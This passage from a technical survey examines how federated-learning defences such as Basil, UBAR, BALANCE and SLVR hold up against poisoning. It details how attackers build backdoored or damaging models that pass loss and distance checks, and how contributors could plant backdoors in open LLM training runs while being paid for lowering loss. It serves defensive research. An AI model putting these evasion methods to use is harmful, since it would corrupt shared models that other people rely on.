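A second version compares error rates instead of losses, and a combined version discards every model that either one flags. Fang and colleagues tested all of them on MNIST with a simple linear classifier, 100 validation images, and 100 participants, 20 of them compromised. The attackers knew only the data and models on the compromised devices. The table shows the share of test images that the final model got wrong.

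| Server's rule | Rule the attack was built for | No attack | Attack, no validation | Attack, loss-based rejection | Attack, combined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 13% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 12% | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Median | Krum | 13% | 17% | 20% | 19% |

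Loss-based rejection completely stopped the attack built for the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest. It did little to protect Krum, and in the last two rows it made the result worse. When rejection makes results worse, Fang and colleagues attribute this to the server discarding honest models.

The test probably fails with Krum because the server leaves out models one at a time. Krum returns a single model, and the attackers' models lie close together. If the server leaves out the malicious model that Krum picked, Krum picks another one almost identical to it, and the loss barely changes. Leaving out a model that Krum didn't pick usually changes nothing. So almost every model seems to have no effect, and the test can't identify which 20 to discard.

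A Basil node avoids this problem because it measures each model's loss separately, so a model's near-copies can't hide its loss. The failure is therefore weak evidence against lowest-loss selection. The attackers also needed no knowledge of the test, since they had designed their models only against the aggregation rule.

In another experiment, which is more relevant to Basil, Fang and colleagues kept the model with the lowest test-set error from any round instead of the last model from training. For a neural network on MNIST, the attack still raised the best model's error from 10% to 69% with Krum and from 6% to 12% with the trimmed mean. The attackers had interfered in every round, so choosing the best model couldn't undo the damage. A Basil node faces the same problem when all its candidates descend from damaged models.

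The server might instead watch for a sudden rise in training error and return to an earlier round. Fang and colleagues point out that this wouldn't work here, because the training error kept falling during the attack but ended at a higher level.

### Why targeted damage is harder to detect

An attack that makes a model worse on most inputs raises its loss on almost any batch. But an attacker who wants the model to fail only on certain inputs can leave its loss on all other inputs unchanged, or even lower it.

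Like the earlier model that failed on 1% of examples, a malicious model that is slightly better than the honest model on ordinary inputs has the lower loss whenever the batch contains no affected inputs. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs are affected, a batch of $B$ examples contains none of them with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^B$. The table assumes that one affected input in the batch is enough to give the malicious model the higher loss, and that its loss on such inputs is 5 higher than the honest model's.

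| Share of inputs affected | Rise in expected loss | Wins at B = 80 | Wins at B = 500 | Wins at B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.02% | practically never | practically never |
| 1% | 0.05 | 45% | 0.7% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 92% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 0.0005 | 99% | 95% | 37% |

To pass the test reliably, the attacker has to limit the damage to inputs that are rare in the validation data. The damage can still be serious, because someone who controls the finished model's inputs, for example by submitting images, can use the affected ones as often as they like. A larger validation batch helps if the node's data contains the affected inputs, but not if they are missing altogether.

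### Including the test in the attack's objective

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack designed to pass an explicit validation check. One of ten participants was malicious and wanted the shared model to label one chosen image of a sandal as a sneaker. The data were IID and came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and shoes. The server applied each update on its own and measured the resulting model's accuracy on validation data. It flagged an update if this accuracy was more than 10 percentage points too low.

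The researchers compared three versions of the attack:

- The first pursued only the chosen error. It succeeded, but the malicious model failed the accuracy check in every round.
- The second also rewarded good performance on ordinary images and similarity to the other participants' updates. The malicious model passed the check in 10 of 15 rounds.
- The third worked on the chosen error and on concealment separately. The malicious model's accuracy stayed close to the shared model's, so it could pass the check. By round 4, the shared model gave the wrong class a probability of 0.88.

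The shared model still reached good accuracy on ordinary images. This is unsurprising, since an error on one of the 10,000 validation images would change the accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

The attackers did not need access to the server's validation data because they had training images from the same distribution, and models that did well on those images also did well on the validation data. In a ring with IID data, a Byzantine node also has data from the same distribution as its neighbors' validation data, so it does not need access either.

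Basil's test is stricter in that an attacker's model must have the lowest loss in a node's candidate set. A model 9 points less accurate than the others would have passed this server's check, but a Basil node would almost certainly find another candidate with a lower loss. Bhagoji and colleagues didn't test whether an attack could produce the lowest-loss model.

But averaging also made the attack harder, because the malicious participant had to exaggerate its update so that the other nine wouldn't dilute it. When the researchers instead gave it 1,000 wrongly labelled copies of the chosen image and let it train normally, averaging removed the error completely. The attack needed much less exaggeration against Krum, which keeps a single update and chose the malicious one in 26 of 40 rounds. Basil also keeps a single contribution, so an attacker there wouldn't need to exaggerate at all.

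### Inputs missing from the validation data

An attacker can also choose inputs that the validation data don't contain. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, call the result an edge-case backdoor. For example, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. A person would easily recognise these planes, but CIFAR-10 contains none in that airline's colours. In another task, a classifier learned to read a 7 as a 1 when the 7 was written in the style of old Swedish church records.

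The malicious participants trained on both ordinary examples and mislabelled rare ones, so that the model would stay accurate on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues report that the attack worked on five tasks, including image recognition and text prediction, when 0.5–1% of participants were malicious. In the main comparison of defences, an attacker took part in one round in ten, so about one in every hundred updates on CIFAR-10 was malicious.

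The strongest versions of the attack got past all five defences in that comparison, including Krum, limits on the size of updates, and random noise added to the shared model. Krum made some attacks stronger because it could discard the honest updates and keep the malicious one. A simpler version, in which attackers could change only their training data, failed against Krum.

None of the five defences measured loss or accuracy on validation data, so the experiments don't show that an edge-case backdoor passes such a test. Its design makes it very likely to pass a test with a threshold, because the validation data doesn't contain the rare inputs it targets and the model does well on the rest. Whether the backdoored model would also have the *lowest* loss in a candidate set depends on how well the attacker trains it on ordinary inputs, and nobody seems to have measured this.

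The attack weakened when honest participants also held some of the rare images with correct labels, because their training partly erased the backdoor. It was still fairly strong when they held half of the images. In Basil, an honest node might detect the backdoor in its validation batch or reduce it in its training step, but only if it has some of these images.

Defences can also harm honest participants with unusual data. In one experiment, ten honest participants held correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected their updates. A loss test on ordinary images wouldn't necessarily reject these updates, but it wouldn't favour them either, because a node can't tell whether a model learned the correct label without a Southwest plane in the batch.

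Wang and colleagues also prove that finding backdoors is hard in general. Checking whether a neural network gives the correct label for every possible input is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. This is a worst-case result, so a practical test might still find many common backdoors.

A second theorem applies to models that can be fooled by small changes to an input, as most neural networks can. Under certain conditions, an attacker can change one layer of such a model so that it gives wrong outputs on chosen inputs but exactly the same outputs as before on a given set of ordinary examples. One condition is that the layer has at least as many units as there are examples in total. The hidden layers of Basil's MNIST network have 100 units each, which is enough for a batch of 80 but too few for a node's whole dataset. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee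 a perfect backdoor against all of a node's data, though an imperfect one may be enough.

### Adaptive attacks since 2025

The results from 2018 to 2020 come from small models and older defences, but a limited search found no later attack designed to be chosen by lowest-loss selection.

Recent attacks mostly target how a server combines updates. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), the attacker controls several participants, knows the server's aggregation rule, and exploits the assumptions about participant behavior that such rules rely on. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack in which the malicious participants don't collude.

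*SLVR* (2025) comes closer, with an attacker that knows the aggregation rule and the validation check and tries to raise the shared model's loss on clean test data. The check uses validation data held by the participants, so the attacker can also falsify the scores from participants it controls. Basil doesn't have this weakness, since each node uses only its own measurements. The attack is also meant to cause general damage, so its results provide little evidence about backdoors.

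Researchers still build loss tests into new defences. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) considers a loss-based filter and a filter that compares the direction of each update with the server's own gradient. The server takes the geometric median of the surviving updates and also trains on its own data to help when participants' data are non-IID. The paper calls the method a heuristic.

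### Open training runs that pay for lower loss

Some open training networks pay contributors according to how much they lower the loss, which gives contributors a reason to game the test. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, Gauntlet, in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They used it in the Templar project to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval and earn tokens of real value, paid through a blockchain.

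In Gauntlet, a participant called a validator samples training data and measures the loss before and after applying a contributor's update. As in Zeno, a larger drop gives a better score. The scores varied a lot from round to round, even for a contributor whose behavior didn't change, so Gauntlet ranks the contributors tested in each round and combines these rankings into a long-term rating. It then averages the updates from the 15 contributors with the best overall scores. In the deployed system, one validator supplied the list of these 15 and so acted much like a central server.

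Lidin and colleagues describe two ways to earn money without doing the work. A contributor could copy someone else's update before the deadline, or register several times and submit the same update under each name. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own portion of the data. The validator compares how much an update lowers the loss on that portion with how much it lowers the loss on random data. An update from someone who trained on the assigned data should usually lower the loss more on that data, while a copied update should not.

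This check detects missing work, not hidden harm. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious contributor might behave in ways the scoring doesn't detect, or do damage with a single bad update before its rating falls. The second risk exists partly because the validators could test only five contributors per round, while 15 entered the average. Most updates were therefore included because of their contributors' earlier scores. Gauntlet scales all updates to the same length so that none can dominate the average.

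*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run with the same mechanism, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on more data, scored 65.6%. Open participation evidently didn't prevent the run from producing a capable model. But MMLU wouldn't reveal a backdoor, and the score doesn't show how many contributors tried to cheat.

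The search found no documented case of a contributor gaming the loss score in either run, but it covered little beyond the two technical reports. Even a thorough search might miss the attacks that matter most here, because a contributor who plants a backdoor while lowering the loss would look like a good contributor and be paid for it. Copying updates to earn tokens, by contrast, leaves some evidence in the scores.

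## What distance checks and outside validators add

Lowest-loss selection uses only each model's loss on one node's data. A node can also measure how far a model is from the node's own, how well it performs on each class, or how it scores on other nodes' data. FedSharp's peak test, described earlier, is one such additional check. Each check stops some harmful models that lowest-loss selection would accept, but can also reject good ones.

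### UBAR's two checks

UBAR's nodes form a network instead of a ring, and they all train at the same time. In each round, node $i$ sends its model $x_i$ to its neighbours, receives theirs, and does the following:

1. It measures the distance $\|x_j - x_i\|$ to each neighbour's model and shortlists the closest ones. If it has $n$ neighbours and a fraction $\rho$ of them are honest, it shortlists $\rho n$.
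2. It measures the loss of its own model and of the shortlisted ones on a batch of its own data.
3. It averages the shortlisted models whose loss is no higher than its own. If there are none, it takes the shortlisted model with the lowest loss.
4. It mixes the result, $R$, with its own model and adds a gradient step from the same batch:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha) R - \lambda \nabla l(x_i)$$

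Here $\lambda$ is the learning rate. Guo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so half of the new model comes from the node's own model. If one of six models that pass both checks is Byzantine, it contributes about 8% of the result, whereas in Basil a selected Byzantine model would contribute all of it.

The distance check stops exaggerated models. Guo and colleagues prove that when nodes average models without any checks, one Byzantine node can shift the model of an honest node several hops away by any amount, if it exaggerates its own model enough to offset the averaging. If every node has ten neighbours, shifting a parameter by 1 at a node three hops away takes an initial change of 11³, or 1,331. A UBAR node would leave such a model off its shortlist whenever it had enough closer ones. The check can also stop a model that has memorised the node's images, if memorising them moved its parameters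 far from the node's own.

The loss check removes models that are close but perform badly, such as a hidden attack that changes an important parameter.

Guo and colleagues tested UBAR on IID data from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 30 honest nodes and batches of 256 images. Byzantine nodes made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network and sent random vectors, models with reversed signs, or hidden-attack models. UBAR trained an accurate model in every case. All the distance-based rules in the comparison failed under the hidden attack when half the nodes were Byzantine. UBAR was also fairly fast, because a node compares its neighbours' models only with its own and not with one another. It took 0.55 seconds per round to combine the models, compared with 4.36 seconds for a decentralised version of Krum and 16.22 seconds for a decentralised version of Bulyan.

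But none of these attacks was designed to keep the loss low. UBAR also requires $\rho$, the honest share of each node's neighbours. Guo and colleagues suggest that a node without this information should assume it has only one honest neighbour, and so shortlist one model.

### Attacks that start from the victim's own model

A Byzantine neighbour that waits for a node's broadcast can send back a near-copy of the node's own model, which will be closer than any honest neighbour's. With ten neighbours, five of them Byzantine, and the $\rho$ of 0.4 that Guo and colleagues used, the node shortlists four models, all of which could be near-copies from attackers. A node that shortlists only one model is even easier to fool.

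The near-copy also has to pass the loss check. With IID data, an attacker can train the copy for a few steps on its own data, which should usually lower the copy's loss slightly. It can then change parameters that don't affect ordinary images, such as the corner-pixel weights described earlier, while keeping the copy close to the node's model.

With non-IID data, an attacker can do more direct damage. Suppose a network the size of Basil's sorts images into two classes. As in the earlier examples, the node's model gives the right class a probability of 0.8, and honest parameters typically differ from the average by 0.01, which puts two honest models about 4.9 apart. If an attacker copies the node's model and raises the output bias for class 1 by 3, the copy is only 3 away from the node's model, closer than any honest model.

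The copy's loss falls from 0.223 to 0.012 on images of class 1 and rises to 1.80 on images of class 2. It therefore passes the loss check at any node where less than about 12% of the batch is class 2. If only such copies pass, the bias in the node's new model is 1.5 higher before its training step, which is just enough to make the model misclassify every image of class 2. The attackers can raise the bias again in the next round.

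### UBAR with one class per node

UBAR failed in Basil's experiment with one class per node even when there were no attackers. Elkordy and colleagues explain that a node keeps only models with a lower loss than its own. A model trained on one class does very well on that class, so the node may reject every neighbour's model and keep only its own, which stops learning from spreading through the network. In a ring, by contrast, a node always continues from another node's model.

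This explanation doesn't quite match UBAR's published rule, which still takes the best shortlisted model and gives it half the weight when no neighbour passes the loss check. A more likely cause may be that nodes accept only neighbours with the same class, since those models would tend to be closest to the node's own and have the lowest loss on its data. The nodes of each class would then learn only from one another and learn nothing about the other nine classes. Either way, the loss check rejects useful honest models because they were trained on different data.

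Sharing 5% of the data through ACDS, which made Basil work in this setting, left UBAR's accuracy low.

### Basil's 16-point lead

Elkordy and colleagues report that Basil's accuracy under attack on IID CIFAR-10 data was about 16 percentage points higher than UBAR's. This lead can't be attributed to Basil's selection rule, because the two methods also train differently.

In one round, a model in Basil's ring can gain a training step at each of the 67 honest nodes, or up to 33,500 steps in 500 rounds. A UBAR node takes 500 steps itself and benefits from other nodes' steps only through averaging. Elkordy and colleagues define a round as the same total number of training steps in both methods, so the comparison is fair in terms of computation, but the steps build on one another much more directly in a ring. UBAR took about 500 rounds to reach its best accuracy, which Basil matched in about 100.

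Basil also outperformed UBAR when there were no attackers, and plain ring training, which does no testing, outperformed both. Comparing the selection rules themselves would require running both rules on the same network.

### BALANCE: closeness without a loss test

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, propose BALANCE, which drops the loss test and keeps a distance check. Node $i$ accepts neighbour $j$'s model in round $t$ of $T$ if

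$$\|x_i - x_j\| \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \|x_i\|$$

where $\|x_i\|$ is the length of the node's own model. With their settings, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, the limit falls from 30% of that length at the start to 11% at the end, because honest models should become more alike. The node averages the models it accepts and gives the result half the weight in its new model. It doesn't need to know how many neighbours are Byzantine. DFL-Dual, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, also relies on similarity to the node's own model, so attackers have the same reason to start from that model.

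Fang and colleagues compared BALANCE with UBAR on MNIST. Four of the 20 nodes were malicious, and each node had ten neighbours. They tested two data splits, one in which 80% of a node's data came from a single class and another in which each node had only three of the ten classes. The table shows the highest test error among the honest nodes.

| Attack | UBAR, 80% one class | BALANCE, 80% one class | UBAR, three classes | BALANCE, three classes |
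|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 10% | 42% | 10% |
| Wrong labels | 14% | 10% | 42% | 14% |
| Training on random inputs | 90% | 11% | 91% | 13% |
| Random vectors | 14% | 10% | 52% | 14% |
| Attack built for the trimmed mean | 14% | 11% | 57% | 14% |
| Attack built for BALANCE | 14% | 11% | 54% | 14% |

BALANCE did better than UBAR in every row, but much of UBAR's error was there without any attack. With three classes per node, UBAR's error was already 42%, which fits the idea that a loss test on skewed data rejects useful neighbours. UBAR's results in the last row are weak evidence about adaptive attacks on loss tests, because that attack was designed against BALANCE.

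When attackers trained on random inputs in the first split, UBAR nodes did far worse than a node that trained alone, which had an error of 29%. Their final models also lay very far apart, which suggests that their parameters had grown enormously. In another version, where each node included its own model among those it combined, UBAR's error was 26% under this attack and 25% without it. A node's own model always passes the loss check, so in that version a node never has to fall back on a neighbour's model that failed the check. The fallback may therefore explain the failure, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On data from the phones of 30 people, where the classifier was much simpler, the same attack left UBAR's error unchanged at 6%.

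UBAR also did worse when nodes dropped out. When each node had a 20% chance of dropping out in any round, UBAR's error under random vectors rose from 14% to 90%, while BALANCE's was 12%. This may be partly because UBAR relies on the honest share of each node's neighbours, which dropouts change from round to round.

### Harm within BALANCE's distance limit

BALANCE's convergence proof allows for any model inside the limit, but its guarantee is very weak with the settings in these experiments. For neural networks, the bound on the average squared gradient contains the term

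$$\frac{4\gamma(1-\alpha)\,G\,W}{\eta}$$

where $G$ is the greatest length a gradient can have, $W$ the greatest length of a model and $\eta$ the learning rate. With the MNIST settings, this comes to $2{,}000\,GW$. But the average squared gradient can never exceed $G^2$ anyway. The bound therefore adds information only if gradients can be more than 2,000 times as long as the model itself, which is very unlikely. BALANCE's good results are experimental evidence, and the proof adds little to them.

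Suppose a node's model has a length of 10. An attacker can copy it, change one parameter by 3 in the first round or by 1.1 near the end, and still pass BALANCE's distance check. If two of every honest node's ten neighbours do this and the node accepts all ten models, the parameter moves by 0.11 per round even at the strictest limit. The limit is measured from the node's current model, so the attackers can repeat the change every round, and the shift accumulates unless honest training reverses it. BALANCE has no loss test that could detect the damage, even when the parameter is important.

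In the experiments, the attack tailored to BALANCE made small changes to honest models and raised the error on MNIST by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence that BALANCE limits general damage. The backdoor test is less informative because the attackers multiplied their models by 20, the number of nodes, to outweigh the others when nodes averaged them. This made the malicious parameter vectors about 20 times as long as honest ones, so the distance check could easily reject them. A backdoor that stays within the distance limit would be a harder test. So would the original hidden attack, which isn't among the nine attacks that Fang and colleagues tried.

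### Testing each class separately

In *Bristle* (2021), Verbraeken, de Vos and Pouwelse combine a distance check with a test of how well a model performs on each class. Scoring each class separately could expose many models that fit only a node's most common class.

In the earlier two-class example, the malicious model, which always favours class 1, has a lower average loss than the honest model at a node where 98% of the images are class 1. But if that node has 500 images, about ten are class 2. On those, the malicious model's loss is 4.605 and the honest model's is 0.223, a difference large enough to detect with ten images.

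The node would have to pick test images from each class separately, because a random batch of 80 has a 20% chance of containing no images of class 2. If the network's last layer has separate weights for each class, the node could accept a neighbour's weights for one class and refuse those for another.

Ten images are not enough to detect subtle damage. With a true gap of 0.05 and the standard deviation of 0.5 used earlier, a node would misrank two models on that class about 38% of the time. If it rejected any model that scored worse than its own on at least one class, it would also reject many honest models by chance. Per-class scores average over all images in a class, so they would not reveal a backdoor that affects only one airline's planes.

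For classes that a node lacks, it has no scores at all, and every way of filling the gap has a cost:

- If the node ignores those classes, the model that always favours class 1 passes at a node with only class 1.
- If it refuses all changes to them, it is safe from that model but learns nothing from its neighbours about the classes on which it most needs help.
- If it trusts a neighbour on unknown classes because the neighbour did well on known ones, an attacker can do well on the known classes and cause damage on the rest.

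### Validation by several participants

Other participants may have the data that a node lacks. In *SLVR*, participants supply the validation data for a central server. The method uses secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique in which several computers calculate a result together without seeing one another's inputs. If $m$ participants are malicious, each round works as follows:

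1. Every participant submits its update and a sample of its data in encoded pieces, which reveal nothing until enough of them come together.
2. For each update, the computers choose a random committee of $2m+1$ participants.
3. They calculate how much the update raises or lowers the shared model's accuracy on each committee member's data.
4. They sort these scores, drop the $m/2$ highest and the $m/2$ lowest, and average the rest.
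5. They discard the $m$ updates with the lowest averages, as well as any that are much longer than the median update, and combine the others.

A model that fits only one participant's data does badly in this test. Suppose each participant has images from only one of ten classes, and two of the 21 committee members have class 1. A model that always answers class 1 is right on all of those two members' images and wrong on everyone else's, so its two good scores are among the five that the method drops. A model that has memorised one participant's images fails in the same way.

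But malicious participants also sit on committees. They can falsify their data to raise the scores of malicious updates and lower those of honest ones. In the paper's adaptive attack, every malicious member gives malicious updates a score of 1, the highest possible, and honest updates −1, the lowest. The paper proves that no other falsification works better for the attackers. It assumes they can enter these scores directly, though in practice they might not find data that produces them.

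The attackers design their updates to push the shared model in the opposite direction from honest training. They choose the largest push that still ranks in the top half of the honest updates when tested on their own data. The table shows accuracy after 500 rounds with 100 participants, 10 of them malicious. The other four rules limit an update's length, direction or distance from a reference, and each was tested against an attack designed for it.

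| Dataset | *SLVR*, ordinary attacks | *SLVR*, adaptive attack | Four other rules, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.4–97.7% | 97.4% | 45.4–96.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.5–87.3% | 83.0% | 58.3–79.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 86.8–92.5% | 83.6% | 18.9–43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2–78.1% | 73.3% | 12.2–29.1% |

These are some of the strongest results for a performance test against attackers who know about it, though the attack might have been too cautious. The attackers aimed to rank in the top half of the 100 updates, but the method keeps 90, so a more harmful update might also have passed.

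The test is slow. In a simulation on a laptop, checking updates from 20 participants for a network with 11 million parameters took about 7 minutes over a fast local connection and 58 minutes over a slower one.

### Dishonest votes and rare harm

The committee size guarantees an honest majority, but dropping $m/2$ scores at each end doesn't always remove every false one. With ten malicious participants, a committee of 21 has about two malicious members on average and more than five about 0.5% of the time. If six malicious members all give a malicious update a score of 1, the method drops five of those scores and averages the sixth with ten honest ones. An update that lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on every honest member's data then gets the same score as one that changes nothing.

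Dropping $m$ scores at each end would leave only the median. With an honest majority, false votes could not move the median outside the range of honest scores.

An honest majority is harder to guarantee in a ring like Basil's. If 33 of the 100 nodes are Byzantine, a committee needs 67 members to guarantee one. Basil at S = 10 has ten nodes test each model, so this would take almost seven times as many tests. A random committee of 21 would need fewer tests, but about 3% of such committees would have a Byzantine majority. Over 500 rounds, the Byzantine nodes send 16,500 models, and committees with a Byzantine majority would test roughly 550 of them.

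A node could instead use outside votes only to reject models that have passed its own test. False votes could never make it accept a model it would otherwise refuse, but they could still block honest models, perhaps leaving the node with no candidate.

More validators help only if some of them hold data that reveal the harm. Even then, the protection against false votes can hide the harm. Suppose a backdoor affects images that only two of 21 committee members have. Those two give the model much lower scores, while the other 19 see nothing wrong. The method discards the five lowest scores, including those two, and the median would ignore them too. A rule that rejected a model because of two low scores would catch this backdoor, but it would also let any two dishonest members block an honest model.
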